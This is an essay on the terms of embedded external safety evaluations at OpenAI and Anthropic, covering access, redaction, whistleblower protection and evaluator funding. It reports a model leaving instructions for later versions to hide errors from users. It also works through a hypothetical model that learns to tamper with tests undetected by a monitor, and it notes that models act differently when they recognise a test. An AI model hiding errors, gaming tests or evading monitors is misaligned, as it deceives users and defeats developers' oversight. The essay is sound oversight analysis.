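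Evaluators may also get more material than they can read, and could miss a problem even when they have a record of it. The team that investigated the Hugging Face attack had so many records to review that it delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, although it considered their judgment and reliability significantly worse than those of human researchers. Ryan Greenblatt, one of the investigators, wrote afterwards that the agents' output was often wrong, overconfident or missing important details.

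Interviews can make up for some of this, because employees know which records are worth asking for. At OpenAI, Apollo can talk freely only to employees the company has approved in advance. If anyone else contacts the team, Apollo must involve OpenAI before the conversation becomes substantive, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). This rule covers the people who most need privacy, such as an engineer who thinks a manager ignored a warning. METR proposed in mid-October that developers allow private interviews with staff. OpenAI says its evaluators can ask to speak to people who are not on the approved list, but the company then learns whom they want to interview.

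Evaluators often discover the right question only after they have started. METR can change direction within its one training run at OpenAI, but it would need new permission to follow a lead into another run. Transluce would have to get that permission within six weeks or wait for the follow-on, which is intended but not yet confirmed. SecureBio is in a similar position at Anthropic, which has said it will consider giving it more access after the current review. If a developer refuses to widen the scope, readers of the final report should at least be able to find out. METR has promised that its report on Anthropic will describe "the scope, access, and other limitations of our work", according to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*.

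### METR's proposal and Altman's pledge

METR had asked for more than OpenAI agreed to. In October it published a proposal for alignment assessments, which would survey misalignment broadly and aim to establish the worst plausible outcomes of a developer's AI agents. OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that the scope of METR's pilot is "less expansive" than this proposal. METR also wanted to analyse incidents inside the company, and gave the Hugging Face attack as its example.

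The proposal also goes further on tools. METR wrote that evaluators running their own experiments should ideally have access to code and infrastructure "comparable to what an employee studying similar questions would typically have", which would include the code that trains the models and the company's simulation tools. Earlier in the summer, METR had called for independent experts to lead or review investigations of the most serious incidents (The Decoder, *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*). It wanted these experts to be able to run the models involved and analyse the training data to trace the misbehaviour to its cause.

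For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), METR had access to participating developers' most capable internal models, including the models' raw reasoning, and to non-public information about how those developers used and monitored AI. The narrower pilot adds checkpoints and records from a particular training run, so METR can study how a behaviour developed as well as whether the model has it. Focusing on one run might also produce firmer conclusions about it than a broad survey would.

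Altman's pledge of employee-like access is harder for OpenAI to meet. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that the evaluators have "very narrow scopes" and that only two of the four seem to be allowed to talk to employees. She probably meant Apollo and Transluce, whose terms both mention researchers who can provide context. She also pointed out that none of the four can read OpenAI's internal Slack, where staff message one another. Those messages may include objections to company decisions, while formal documents usually record only the decisions.

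thezvi raised another objection, that none of the four pilots checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments. Amodei had put that task first when he proposed embedded evaluators. Apollo could find no subversion, and Transluce could approve of the alignment tests, without either of them learning whether OpenAI had completed the safeguards it promised before a release. Transluce's follow-on work would come closest, because it includes information on how test results affect release decisions.

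In response to such criticism, OpenAI told NPR there are currently no standards for embedded evaluations and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. Lama Ahmad, who leads the company's assurance work, said the evaluators were getting "deep access" to some of its most sensitive tools and models. OpenAI also presented the pilots as supporting its commitments under the White House accord. thezvi found this plausible but noticed that the announcement didn't mention Altman's pledge.

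OpenAI is right that there is no standard, which may explain why its four agreements differ so much, but this doesn't explain the missing Slack access very well. Altman himself made the comparison with an employee, and most employees can read internal messages and talk to a colleague without asking permission. The need to protect private information and trade secrets is a better defence, since a company's messages are full of both, but OpenAI could address those concerns by opening only the channels about safety and training.

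In fairness to OpenAI, METR's access at Anthropic is the best either company has offered, and SecureBio's narrow review at Anthropic looks more like one of OpenAI's pilots. The AI policy advocate Nathan Calvin called OpenAI's terms for METR "extremely narrow" but considered the four pilots reasonable collaborations if OpenAI treats them as a first step. The work planned with Transluce in 2027 will be an early test of whether access deepens.

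### How access limits what an evaluator can conclude

An evaluator needs only a customer account and one clear example to prove that a model can misbehave. Showing that a model does not misbehave is much harder, because the result covers only what the evaluator examined. Limited access therefore weakens reassuring findings the most, and these are the findings a developer is most likely to advertise.

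*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper et al., 2024) makes the technical case for deeper access. With "black-box" access, an auditor can only send a model questions and read its answers. "White-box" access lets the auditor examine and adjust the model's internal workings, which allows stronger attacks and better explanations of the model's behavior. "Outside-the-box" access provides information about the model's development, such as training data, code, documentation and the company's own test results. Casper and colleagues concluded that both kinds of deeper access allow much more scrutiny, and that auditors should disclose what access they had so that readers can interpret the results.

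By these definitions, Goodfire's work at OpenAI is mostly white-box, because it studies model internals. Apollo, METR and Transluce all get a good deal of outside-the-box information, but OpenAI selects much of it, so an evaluator can draw sound conclusions about the records it received and still be wrong about the company as a whole.

METR's recent work at Anthropic illustrates what deeper access can change. METR spent months studying how much AI systems speed up Anthropic's own research, and estimated that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a wide uncertainty range of 1.3 to 3 times. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thezvi argues that someone looking only at public models could still have seen a single jump and otherwise steady progress, but that the data on unreleased models made that reading untenable.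 He adds that METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration, so the investigation seems to have changed their minds.

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage et al., 2026) proposes four "AI Assurance Levels" to show how much confidence an audit deserves. They range from audits of particular systems over a limited period to continuous verification that would hold up even if the company tried to deceive the auditor. Most of OpenAI's pilots seem to belong near the bottom, because they are short or narrow and rely on material that OpenAI selects. METR's arrangement at Anthropic could reach a higher level if it continues for years, but not the top one while Anthropic controls the computers and keeps whole categories of records closed.

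A label of this kind would help readers who never see the contract. Without it, they can't tell whether "Apollo found no evidence of subversion" is based on six people reading whatever they liked for a year or only a selection for four months.

### A claim about training that the finished model can't settle

Tests of the finished model do not settle Apollo's first claim, that training gave the model no incentive for subversion. The concern has some practical basis, since The Geek reports that OpenAI found GPT-5.6 Sol leaving instructions during training for later versions of itself to hide errors and unwanted behaviour from users.

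Suppose a developer trains a model on programming tasks, and some attempts earn a high score by tampering with the tests instead of solving the problem. A monitor flags the tampering it detects. Partway through training, the developer starts to penalise flagged attempts, and the flags almost disappear. The model may have learned to stop tampering, or to tamper only in ways the monitor doesn't detect. In the second case, training rewarded the model for deceiving its developer.

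An evaluator with only the finished model might give it 1,000 similar tasks and find no tampering. If the model tampered in more than about 0.3% of such tasks, the probability of a clean result would be below 5%. But this calculation assumes that the model behaves the same way in a test as in real work. A model that recognises the test may behave differently, and according to OpenAI's *How we measure alignment*, the results can then look better or worse than they should. In one OpenAI study, models that often reasoned about a test's purpose respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests. A clean result is therefore some evidence of good behaviour, but the model could have produced it after either kind of training.

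An evaluator can use training records to distinguish between the two explanations. The evaluator takes 10,000 attempts from before the penalty and 10,000 from after it, then reads 500 randomly chosen unflagged attempts from each period. The figures below are invented and assume that every flag is correct.

| | Before the penalty | After the penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Flagged as tampering | 400 | 20 |
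| Tampering found in 500 unflagged attempts | 5 (1%) | 20 (4%) |
| Estimated tampering in all attempts | 496 (about 5%) | 419 (about 4%) |
| Share of tampering that the monitor caught | about 81% | about 5% |

Flags fell by 95%, but tampering hardly fell. The share of tampering cases that the monitor caught dropped from four in five to about one in twenty. If the unflagged cases also earned high scores, the evaluator has good evidence that training rewarded concealment. If the second sample of 500 had contained no tampering, the evaluator could instead have concluded that the rate among unflagged attempts was probably below 0.6% and that the penalty had mostly worked.

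An evaluator needs to see the unflagged attempts. One who received only the flagged attempts would see their number drop from 400 to 20 and might credit the developer with an improvement. Apollo's published terms include flagged behaviour, records of interventions in training and "relevant training data", but they don't clearly include a random sample of unflagged attempts. METR's terms cover the attempts themselves, but only for the one large run.

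An evaluator could test whether the penalty caused the change by going back to a checkpoint from just before it and repeating the next stage of training without the penalty. If the tampering stayed easy to spot in that version, the penalty would be the likely cause. The experiment requires training code and a lot of computing power. METR's October proposal asked for access to training code, but OpenAI's published terms for METR's pilot don't mention it.

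## What evaluators and employees are allowed to disclose

An evaluator working inside OpenAI must let the company read its report before publication, even if it has found that training taught a model to hide its tampering. OpenAI can ask the evaluator to remove parts of the report. The evaluator may also need OpenAI's formal confirmation, or evidence of its own, to publish something it learned by talking to staff. These terms, from November 2026, are looser than those OpenAI required in June, but they still give the company considerable control over the evidence readers see.

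### From an evaluator's notes to a published report

OpenAI set out its general approach on 22 September 2026, in a document by Lama Ahmad that lists four areas for assessment and seven principles. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI names the four things it wants safety assessors to test* that developers would get time to fix a problem before the evaluator published it, and could request redactions. OpenAI also wrote that evaluators should be able to "reach their own conclusions about the effectiveness of our safeguards".

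Much of the document concerns safety claims, which are specific assertions about a model that evidence can test, and safety cases, which combine such claims into an argument that the company is managing a risk adequately. OpenAI wants evaluators to check whether its teams followed the conditions of a safety case. On paper, an evaluator who reports that OpenAI skipped one of its own tests is doing what the company asked.

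OpenAI's November announcement, *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, includes protocols on attestation, disputes and publication. Two of the evaluators have described how such terms apply to them. Apollo Research will publish two reports, one on training incentives and one on tests, internal use and detectability. Both will include the questions it could not assess.

Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* states that the nonprofit has "editorial control over our report". OpenAI receives the report before release and can request redactions of "intellectual property and other non-public information". If the two disagree, Transluce first goes to its contact at OpenAI, and can then go to the company's executives and to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. Transluce can also approach the committee directly. The committee will receive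 the complete findings, including anything left out of the public version.

Transluce calls this committee independent, and it is probably the best group within OpenAI to hear a finding that managers would rather keep quiet. OpenAI said in 2024 that it could delay a release until the company dealt with the committee's concerns. But the committee is part of the organisation under assessment. Transluce names no outside arbitrator and doesn't say who decides if the two sides can't agree.

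Transluce also does not say how long OpenAI may spend reading the report. Its pilot starts in early December and should end around mid-January, so a review of two or three months could delay the report until after the follow-on assessment had started. Transluce might then hesitate to start a dispute with OpenAI while the company was still deciding how much to show it.

Transluce's strictest term covers models that OpenAI uses internally but hasn't released. Transluce will have access to at least one of these, and its agreement "prevents us from publishing results related to internal-only models". OpenAI doesn't have to request a redaction or give a reason. If OpenAI decided never to release a model because it behaved badly, the public might never learn what Transluce had found.

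### Whether OpenAI can block an unfavourable finding

Apollo's own account of its terms is a better source on what it can publish than press coverage, which can give the impression that OpenAI can remove whatever it dislikes. EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reports that OpenAI "may remove confidential information" from Apollo's final report. Mother Jones objected to the company "having final say on much of what is being investigated", but that complaint is largely about access, which OpenAI does control.

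According to that account, which thezvi quotes, OpenAI can ask Apollo to take out confidential material, even if Apollo's conclusions rest on it, but not "simply because a finding is unfavorable". Apollo can also explain how any redactions affect its conclusions and its readers' ability to judge them. UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* reports that OpenAI made a similar promise about access, agreeing not to conceal data merely because it could make the company look bad.

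As written, these November terms give OpenAI no veto over Apollo's conclusions. That is a real improvement on June, when METR evaluated the model GPT-5.6 Sol under a standard non-disclosure agreement. METR (2026) disclosed that OpenAI's communications and legal team "required review and approval of this post", and a company with that right can block a report for any reason.

OpenAI still has a lot of influence over how convincing a report is. Suppose Apollo concluded that OpenAI's monitors miss most attempts at subversion, and OpenAI got Apollo to remove the catch rate, the test method and every example. The report would still include the conclusion, along with a note that redactions had weakened the public case for it. If OpenAI then disputed the conclusion, readers would have to decide which organisation to believe without seeing the data.

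The word "simply" also gives OpenAI some discretion, because most embarrassing facts about a company's internal work are confidential too, so it will usually have a second reason for wanting them removed. A fair test is whether OpenAI would have withheld the same kind of information if the result had been good. If it would let Apollo publish that a monitor caught 97% of attempts, it can't reasonably call a figure of 40% a trade secret. Transluce's phrase "other non-public information" is even broader, since it covers nearly everything an embedded evaluator sees.

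Apollo Research's main safeguard is its right to discuss the restrictions, which Apollo calls "meta-transparency". Its *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes OpenAI's agreement to this as "an essential part of this pilot". Transluce promises to report what access it requested, what OpenAI approved or declined, and how this affected its conclusions.

These rights are only useful if evaluators are willing to annoy their host, as Apollo apparently is. On 4 December, EconoTimes quoted Alex Meinke, Apollo's head of research, as saying that OpenAI had treated the assignment as covering "one part of one model's training". If the quotation is accurate, Apollo publicly criticised the arrangement less than three weeks after announcing it.

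### A skipped safety check

Apollo has a stricter rule for what it hears from employees, which it can't publish "unless OpenAI provides formal attestation, or we can independently establish the finding", according to the terms thezvi quotes. An attestation is a formal statement in which the developer confirms a fact. OpenAI told NPR it has a process for giving evaluators statements about things they learned informally.

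Imagine that OpenAI requires a sabotage test before its staff may use a new model internally. An engineer OpenAI has approved for interviews tells Apollo that a team skipped the test in March because it was behind schedule. Apollo asks OpenAI to attest to this. What Apollo may publish depends on OpenAI's answer and on what Apollo can prove for itself.

| OpenAI's answer | Apollo's own evidence | What Apollo may publish |
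|---|---|---|
| Attests | Not needed | The skipped test, as a fact OpenAI has confirmed |
| Declines | Records that establish the omission | The skipped test, as Apollo's own finding, subject to redaction requests |
| Declines | None, or too little | That OpenAI declined to attest, and how this limits Apollo's conclusions |

It would be hard for Apollo to prove independently that nobody ran the sabotage test in March. An empty results folder isn't enough if the team could have saved the results elsewhere. A checklist on which a manager wrote "waived" would settle the question, as would a complete log of every test on that model. Apollo could also run the test itself to learn how the model behaves, but that wouldn't show whether anyone had checked in March.

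Without proof, Apollo could write that OpenAI had declined to provide an attestation about testing before internal use, and that Apollo therefore couldn't conclude that OpenAI had completed every required test. Apollo probably couldn't add that an engineer had described a skipped test, because it may not publish that information. The more precisely Apollo described the missing attestation, the closer it would come to breaking the rule.

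Readers would also have trouble interpreting the refusal. OpenAI can't attest to something false, so it would have to decline if the engineer had made a mistake. Suppose employees make 100 reports like this one and 70 are true. OpenAI attests to half of the true ones and declines the other 35, along with all 30 false ones. Only 54% of the 65 declined reports are true, down from 70% of all 100. In this example, a refusal makes the engineer's account somewhat less likely to be true, even though OpenAI refused to confirm half of the true reports.

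OpenAI could make its answers more informative by either confirming each claim, denying it in writing or stating that it won't answer. A false denial would be much riskier for the company than a refusal, because a witness or document could later contradict it. OpenAI might still often refuse to answer. California sued the company in November, according to ITPro, and its lawyers are unlikely to welcome a formal admission that the state could use in court.

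The request for an attestation could also expose the engineer. If only three people knew about the skipped test, OpenAI could make a good guess at who had talked. Apollo could reduce this danger by asking OpenAI to confirm the date and result of every required test on every model it was examining, whether or not anybody had complained.

### The dismissals of October 2026

OpenAI's staff have reason to be careful about what they share. In October 2026 the company fired three safety researchers who, according to thezvi, had been closely involved with the METR report on the Hugging Face attack. CNBC (2026) quotes a spokesperson as saying they had violated company policies "on accessing and handling sensitive company information".

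Two of the three, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, said they believed OpenAI had dismissed them because of how they communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputed this, saying that it was finalising contracts with outside evaluators and that working with independent safety organisations remained a core part of its safety work.

Neither side disputes that the dismissals happened or that OpenAI gave the handling of sensitive information as its reason. The two explanations may refer to the same conduct. If a researcher gave an evaluator a document without permission, OpenAI could call that mishandling sensitive information, while the researcher could call it helping an evaluator. They would then disagree about whether the rule was clear, whether OpenAI enforced it equally when people shared documents for other reasons, and whether the offence deserved dismissal.

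Nobody outside OpenAI can check its explanation without knowing what the three shared, with whom, and what permission they had. The statements CNBC quotes include none of this. OpenAI may have good reasons for not publishing these details, since employers seldom discuss the personnel records of people they have fired.

In November all three criticised the terms of the new pilots. According to thezvi, who sides with them on this, they argued that the structure makes it easy for OpenAI to keep things hidden. Balesni also said that the negotiations he had seen between OpenAI and outside auditors took place in the week he left. So the company was bargaining over what evaluators could learn at about the time it fired people who had worked with evaluators, though the timing doesn't establish why it fired them.

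Even if OpenAI's dismissals were entirely justified, they could make other employees less willing to speak. Those employees can't see the evidence either. They know that three people who worked with evaluators lost their jobs, but they have to guess which message or document was the problem. An engineer who guesses wrong could lose a salary and perhaps valuable stock, while the benefits of speaking up go mostly to other people, so the safest course is to say less than the rules allow.

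Some evidence of this effect comes from Balesni, one of the people OpenAI fired. According to CNBC, he wrote on X that former colleagues were "afraid to speak" and worried that someone would search their personal phones for messages to him and to third parties. He has an obvious grievance, and the colleagues are anonymous, so it is hard to tell how common the fear is.

An evaluator might not notice that employees were holding back. If Apollo interviewed 20 engineers and none mentioned a skipped test, perhaps no test was skipped, or the engineers didn't feel safe talking about it. Frightened employees would presumably still discuss routine matters but keep quiet about whatever could hurt the company most, so the interviews would make OpenAI look better than it is.

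### What protects an employee who talks to an evaluator

OpenAI's *Raising Concerns Policy* bans retaliation against employees who raise concerns in good faith, including concerns about serious safety risks to society as well as violations of law. OpenAI says in its public summary of the policy that employees have the right to report to government agencies, including the Securities and Exchange Commission and California's attorney general. Employees have also had an anonymous hotline since April 2024.

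The AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI) described OpenAI's policy as the most comprehensive public commitment from any frontier AI company. At the time, Anthropic had published a policy on breaches of its Responsible Scaling Policy, while xAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had not yet published whistleblowing policies.

An embedded evaluator is neither a government agency nor one of the company's own reporting channels. If an engineer told Apollo about a skipped test, OpenAI could treat that as raising a concern in good faith or as giving confidential information to an outsider. Approval for interviews helps, but the engineer may not know whether it covers another team's failings.

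California law has a similar gap. The state's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, bans retaliation against certain safety staff who report a catastrophic danger or a violation of the Act. It protects reports to the attorney general, to federal authorities, and to people inside the company who have authority over the employee or the power to investigate, but it doesn't mention private evaluators. An engineer who wanted the surest protection would have to report the skipped test to one of the listed recipients, even if they also told Apollo. The engineer's case would be stronger if OpenAI had promised the test in its published safety framework, because the Act requires large developers to comply with their own frameworks.

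OpenAI could close much of this gap with a written rule that anything an employee tells a named evaluator, within the agreed scope, counts as an authorised disclosure. The evaluator would still have to keep what it learned confidential, including any trade secrets that came up in an interview. Managers would have no right to ask what an employee had said. If OpenAI wanted to dismiss an employee over contact with evaluators, it could first have an outside lawyer examine the evidence, which would protect both the employee and the company's credibility.

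### Keeping secrets without controlling the report

OpenAI has good reasons to keep some of the evaluators' findings secret. A report might describe a prompt that gets a model to help with a cyberattack, or a kind of tampering that the company's monitors consistently miss. Publishing either before OpenAI had fixed the weakness would help attackers. A rival could also learn a lot from the code and training records that Apollo is due to see, which include the rewards models earned, according to UA.News.

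For decades, security researchers have usually told a software's maker about an unfixed vulnerability before telling the public. OpenAI's *Outbound coordinated disclosure policy* (2025) follows this practice for flaws that OpenAI finds in other companies' products. If the maker hasn't fixed a flaw within 90 days, Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for such flaws, normally publishes the details anyway. Since 2025, the team has also announced its reports within about a week of making them, naming the product but not explaining how to exploit the flaw.

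An AI evaluator could likewise announce immediately that it had found a serious weakness in a developer's monitoring, then publish the details on a date set in the contract. Ninety days may be too short when the developer has to retrain a model. A longer period would be reasonable as long as both sides agreed on it before anyone knew what the evaluator would find.

Trade secrets need a different solution, because they remain sensitive after a bug is fixed. The developer and the evaluator could agree in advance which results the evaluator will publish, such as the share of tampering that a monitor caught and whether each required test took place. The training recipe would stay secret. OpenAI would agree to the list before it knew the results, so it couldn't release only the favorable ones.

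A neutral reader, such as a retired judge with technical advisers or a government AI institute, could settle the remaining disputes over redaction. The reader would see the full report and decide whether each disputed passage contained a security risk or a trade secret. In American freedom of information lawsuits, government agencies often have to list the documents they are withholding and justify each omission. An evaluator could publish a similar list, with entries like "two paragraphs on how to evade a monitor, withheld until 1 June". Adding one vetted reader would increase the risk of a leak, as developers may object, but only slightly, because the evaluator's whole team would already have seen the material.

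## Who chooses and pays the evaluator

An evaluator with a contractual right to criticise a developer may hesitate to use that right if the developer decides whether to hire the evaluator again. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, told CNBC that an auditor who publishes an unfavourable report has to wonder, "Is my business going to dry up?" Refusing the developer's money only partly solves this problem, because the developer can still decline to invite the evaluator back.

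### What the evaluators receive now

CNBC reports that Anthropic chose Accenture and pays it directly, citing "the importance and urgency of this work", but would prefer pooled or government funding in the long term. In pooled funding, several companies or a government contribute money, and a body that no single developer controls pays it to evaluators. Asianet Newsable reports that Anthropic plans to fund different evaluators in different ways until such a system exists. Outsiders haven't seen the Accenture contract, so they can't tell how easily Anthropic could end it after a report it disliked.

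METR relies on donations and refuses money from AI companies. It also turns down gifts made or directed by people who work at frontier developers. Its supporters include Schmidt Sciences, the Packard Foundation, the Pew Charitable Trusts, individuals from the trading firm Jane Street, and the UK's AI Security Institute. A small part of its income comes from a contract with the European AI Office. METR told CNBC that OpenAI did not pay it for investigating the Hugging Face attack.

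METR accepts free use of AI companies' models, in amounts it calls significant. In a disclosure quoted by NPR, it wrote that this free computing and its work with unreleased models "incentivize[s] a cordial relationship with AI companies". Access to the models probably matters more to METR than the money it saves on computing. Without access, it would have much less to publish and might find it harder to attract researchers and donors.

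OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) states that the company offers all its outside assessors compensation, through direct payment or subsidised use of its models, and that some decline. It adds that "no payment is ever contingent on the results". It is unclear whether Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire accepted payment for the November 2026 pilots and, if so, how much.

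OpenAI published sample clauses from its contracts along with that policy. The clauses label the evaluator a "Supplier" and define the terms of the agreement as confidential information. If the pilots use similar clauses, an evaluator would need OpenAI's permission to tell readers how much it was paid.

Some evaluators also have investors. Vals AI, a for-profit company that tests models on industry-specific tasks, announced a $40 million funding round in August, according to CNBC. Investors can fund an evaluator for a few years without money from developers, but they eventually want a return, and developers are among the most likely customers.

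### Why future work matters more than today's fee

A small model shows how the prospect of future work can influence a report. Suppose an evaluator has found worrying but ambiguous evidence about an AI system. It can write a mild report that stresses the ambiguity or a harsh one that stresses the danger. Let F be today's fee and V the value of future work for the same developer. The developer hires the evaluator again with probability m after a mild report and h after a harsh one. If the evaluator writes a mild report, a serious failure later comes out with probability c, and the evaluator would then lose reputation worth R.

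- A mild report is worth F + mV − cR.
- A harsh report is worth F + hV.

The current fee is the same whether the report is mild or harsh, so it drops out of the comparison. The mild report pays better when (m − h)V is greater than cR, that is, when the future work a harsh report would put at risk is worth more than the expected damage to the evaluator's reputation from a mild one. OpenAI's promise that payment never depends on results rules out a bonus for a favorable report, but it doesn't affect this calculation, because the developer can still choose another evaluator next time.

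The following numbers are invented. The fee is $2 million, future work is worth $10 million, and a publicly exposed failure would cost the evaluator $20 million. When the developer chooses, it rehires the evaluator 90% of the time after a mild report and 50% of the time after a harsh one. The probability of exposure is 10%, except in the last row.

| Arrangement | Value of a mild report | Value of a harsh report |
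|---|---|---|
| Developer chooses and pays | 2 + 9 − 2 = $9 million | 2 + 5 = $7 million |
| A pool pays, but the developer still chooses | 2 + 9 − 2 = $9 million | 2 + 5 = $7 million |
| A third body assigns and pays, with a 70% chance of more work either way | 2 + 7 − 2 = $7 million | 2 + 7 = $9 million |
| Developer chooses and pays, but exposure is 30% likely | 2 + 9 − 6 = $5 million | 2 + 5 = $7 million |

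When the developer chooses and pays the evaluator, a mild report is worth $2 million more to the evaluator than a harsh one. When a third body assigns the work without considering whether the developer liked the last report, the harsh report is worth $2 million more. Paying the evaluator from a pool makes no difference if the developer still chooses the evaluator. Anthropic's statement about long-term funding covered where the money should come from, but not whether Anthropic would still choose who receives it.

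The same calculation applies to METR if V stands for future access instead of income. METR's refusal of fees makes V smaller, but probably not zero. For Accenture, V could be much larger than the value of the evaluation contract, because Accenture also sells Anthropic's products to its clients.

Some of the restrictions OpenAI places on its evaluators would make a mild report safer for them to write. Confidentiality makes it less likely that anyone will discover what an evaluator played down. If someone does, a narrow scope limits the harm to the evaluator, which can truthfully say that the failure was in a model or training run it never saw.

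Real evaluators also care about accuracy, and many of them took this work because AI worries them. A harsh report might even bring METR more donations. The model shows only the direction of the financial incentive, and an evaluator may not notice its influence when deciding whether an ambiguous result belongs in the summary or in an appendix.

### The experiment in Gujarat

The best evidence on changing these incentives comes from factory pollution in the Indian state of Gujarat. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues ran a two-year experiment with the state's pollution regulator, described in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013). Since 1996 the Gujarat High Court had required factories with high pollution potential to submit a yearly audit. Each factory hired and paid its own auditor, who was supposed to visit three times a year to measure pollution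 in its air and wastewater.

The regulator recertified audit teams every two years and could disqualify auditors who filed false reports. A firm could audit the same factory for at most three years in a row. Despite these safeguards, auditors and factories told the researchers that an audit report could cost as little as 10,000 to 15,000 rupees (roughly $200 to $300). Factories in the unreformed system reported paying 24,000 rupees on average, but a proper audit of a typical textile plant cost around 40,000. Many auditors apparently hadn't taken all the measurements they reported.

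The researchers randomly divided 473 factories into two groups. One group of 240 kept the existing system, and the other 233 got a reformed one with four changes:

1. The researchers randomly assigned an auditor to each factory, which had to accept it.
2. A central pool paid auditors a flat 45,000 rupees per audit, enough to cover the work and leave a small profit.
3. Staff from independent engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks and without warning.
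4. In the second year, pay depended on accuracy. The more accurate half of the auditors received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

The factories did not pay into the pool, which the researchers had raised for the study.

To compare the two systems, the researchers had the colleges take the same kind of readings at factories in both groups near the end of the second year. The table shows the results for all pollutants, and then for fine particles from boiler chimneys, where "just under the limit" means between 75% and 100% of it.

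| | Existing system | Reformed system |
|---|---|---|
| Audit readings that falsely showed compliance, all pollutants | 29% | about 5% |
| Particle readings just under the limit, according to auditors | 73% | 39% |
| Particle readings just under the limit, according to re-checks | 19% | 14% |

Under the existing system, auditors reported that 93% of factories met the particle limit, but the re-checks showed that 59% exceeded it. The reform cut false reports of compliance by about 80%, though auditors in the reformed system still reported suspiciously many readings just under the limit.

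Nine audit firms in the first year and 15 in the second worked in both groups at the same time. These firms reported more pollution at factories under the new rules than at those under the old ones, so honest firms moving into the reformed group can't explain the result. Bazerman and others had argued that auditors who are deeply involved in a client's interests find it psychologically impossible to be impartial, but Duflo and colleagues point out that in Gujarat the same people became considerably more truthful when their incentives changed.

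The factories in the reformed group also polluted less. About six months after the last audit visits, their average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower than the other group's, mostly because their wastewater was cleaner. When the researchers capped the most extreme readings, the reduction shrank to between 0.11 and 0.14. The share of readings within the legal limit barely rose, because the dirtiest factories made nearly all the improvement.

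These were the factories the regulator was most likely to punish severely. It threatened closure or cut off utilities in more than 70% of cases when a reading was over ten times the limit, but in fewer than 10% when the reading was less than one and a half times the limit. Truthful audits seem to have reduced pollution because a public authority was ready to punish the violations they revealed.

The experiment can't show that central payment alone would have worked, because every factory in the reformed group got all the changes together and the sample was too small to test each one separately. Duflo and colleagues expected that auditors who were paid more but not monitored would have kept the extra money or passed it back to their clients. If auditors had been paid centrally but not assigned, factories could also have kept shopping for a lenient one.

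The evidence on two of the parts, the accuracy bonus and the re-checks, is weaker. Reported pollution in the reformed group jumped by about 0.26 standard deviations at the start of the second year, when the bonus began, which suggests that the bonus had an effect of its own. Auditors who had recently been re-checked also became more accurate at factories in the unreformed group. Neither comparison was randomised. The researchers also warned that the benefits might fade after two years, for example if the re-checkers began colluding with auditors.

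### What happened when bond issuers began to pay

Credit-rating agencies judge how likely a borrower is to repay its debts. Investors once paid for these ratings, but in the early 1970s the large American agencies began charging bond issuers instead. Moody's changed first, and Standard & Poor's (S&P) followed in 1974, so for a few years the two agencies rated the same bonds while issuers paid Moody's and investors paid S&P.

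*Does it matter who pays for bond ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2012) compares S&P's ratings with those Moody's gave the same bonds. S&P's ratings were lower while it still charged investors. After it began charging issuers, its ratings rose and the difference disappeared. They rose only where S&P could expect higher fees or the bond was of lower credit quality, the cases in which its conflict of interest was greater.

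That last detail makes an innocent explanation harder to believe, because if S&P had simply adopted a more generous method in 1974, the ratings of small, safe bonds should have risen too. But the comparison doesn't show which ratings were more accurate, since S&P could have been too strict before the change. It is also weaker evidence than a randomised experiment because it is a historical comparison involving one agency.

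The Progressive Policy Institute, a think tank, concluded that having issuers pay for ratings gives investors a stronger and less biased signal than the alternatives, despite the potential conflict of interest. It points out that even among the mortgage securities at the centre of the 2008 financial crisis, those with higher ratings defaulted less often. This is a reasonable argument that the ratings contained useful information, but an agency can rank every security correctly and still rate all of them too high.

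Changing who pays can also introduce a different bias. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Investor-Paid Credit Ratings and Conflicts of Interest* (2018) describes research in which participants' ratings favoured their investor client's position. The bias was smaller when the rated company had more sophisticated investors, who could presumably recognise a slanted rating. An AI evaluator that relies on donors could face similar pressure, because donors who fear a catastrophe might prefer alarming reports. An evaluator that kept finding low risk might then worry about its next grant.

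### How much of this applies to AI

Random assignment needs a supply of interchangeable evaluators. Forty-two audit firms worked in the Gujarat study in its first year, and auditors wanted more assigned work than was available. METR has fewer than 50 full-time staff, and the other leading evaluators have different specialities, so SecureBio, for example, can't replace Apollo on a question about subversion. If only two organisations can answer a question, the developer can easily predict who will be assigned, even if the choice between them is random.

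The scarcity of evaluators may also protect them. If OpenAI dropped METR after a harsh report, it would struggle to find an equally reputable replacement, and journalists would notice. In the model, this raises h, the chance that an evaluator returns after bad news. Duflo and colleagues write that reputation works better in markets with few auditors, but that recent American history shows it isn't enough without oversight, even in very concentrated markets.

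The re-checks in Gujarat worked because everyone agreed on how to measure pollution. The colleges tested for the same pollutants at the same places with the same equipment, so a large difference from the auditor's reading was a good sign of a false report. AI evaluators have no method as settled as this. When METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol in June, it warned that its main measurement depended heavily on how it handled the test runs. A second evaluator could honestly make different choices and get a very different number.

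A saved AI checkpoint, though, is easier to re-check than a factory's wastewater because it doesn't change from day to day. If the first evaluator kept its test questions, settings and scoring rules, another could repeat a random fifth of the tests on the same checkpoint. This would catch invented results and many careless mistakes, but it wouldn't show whether the first evaluator had asked the right questions or judged the remaining risk sensibly.

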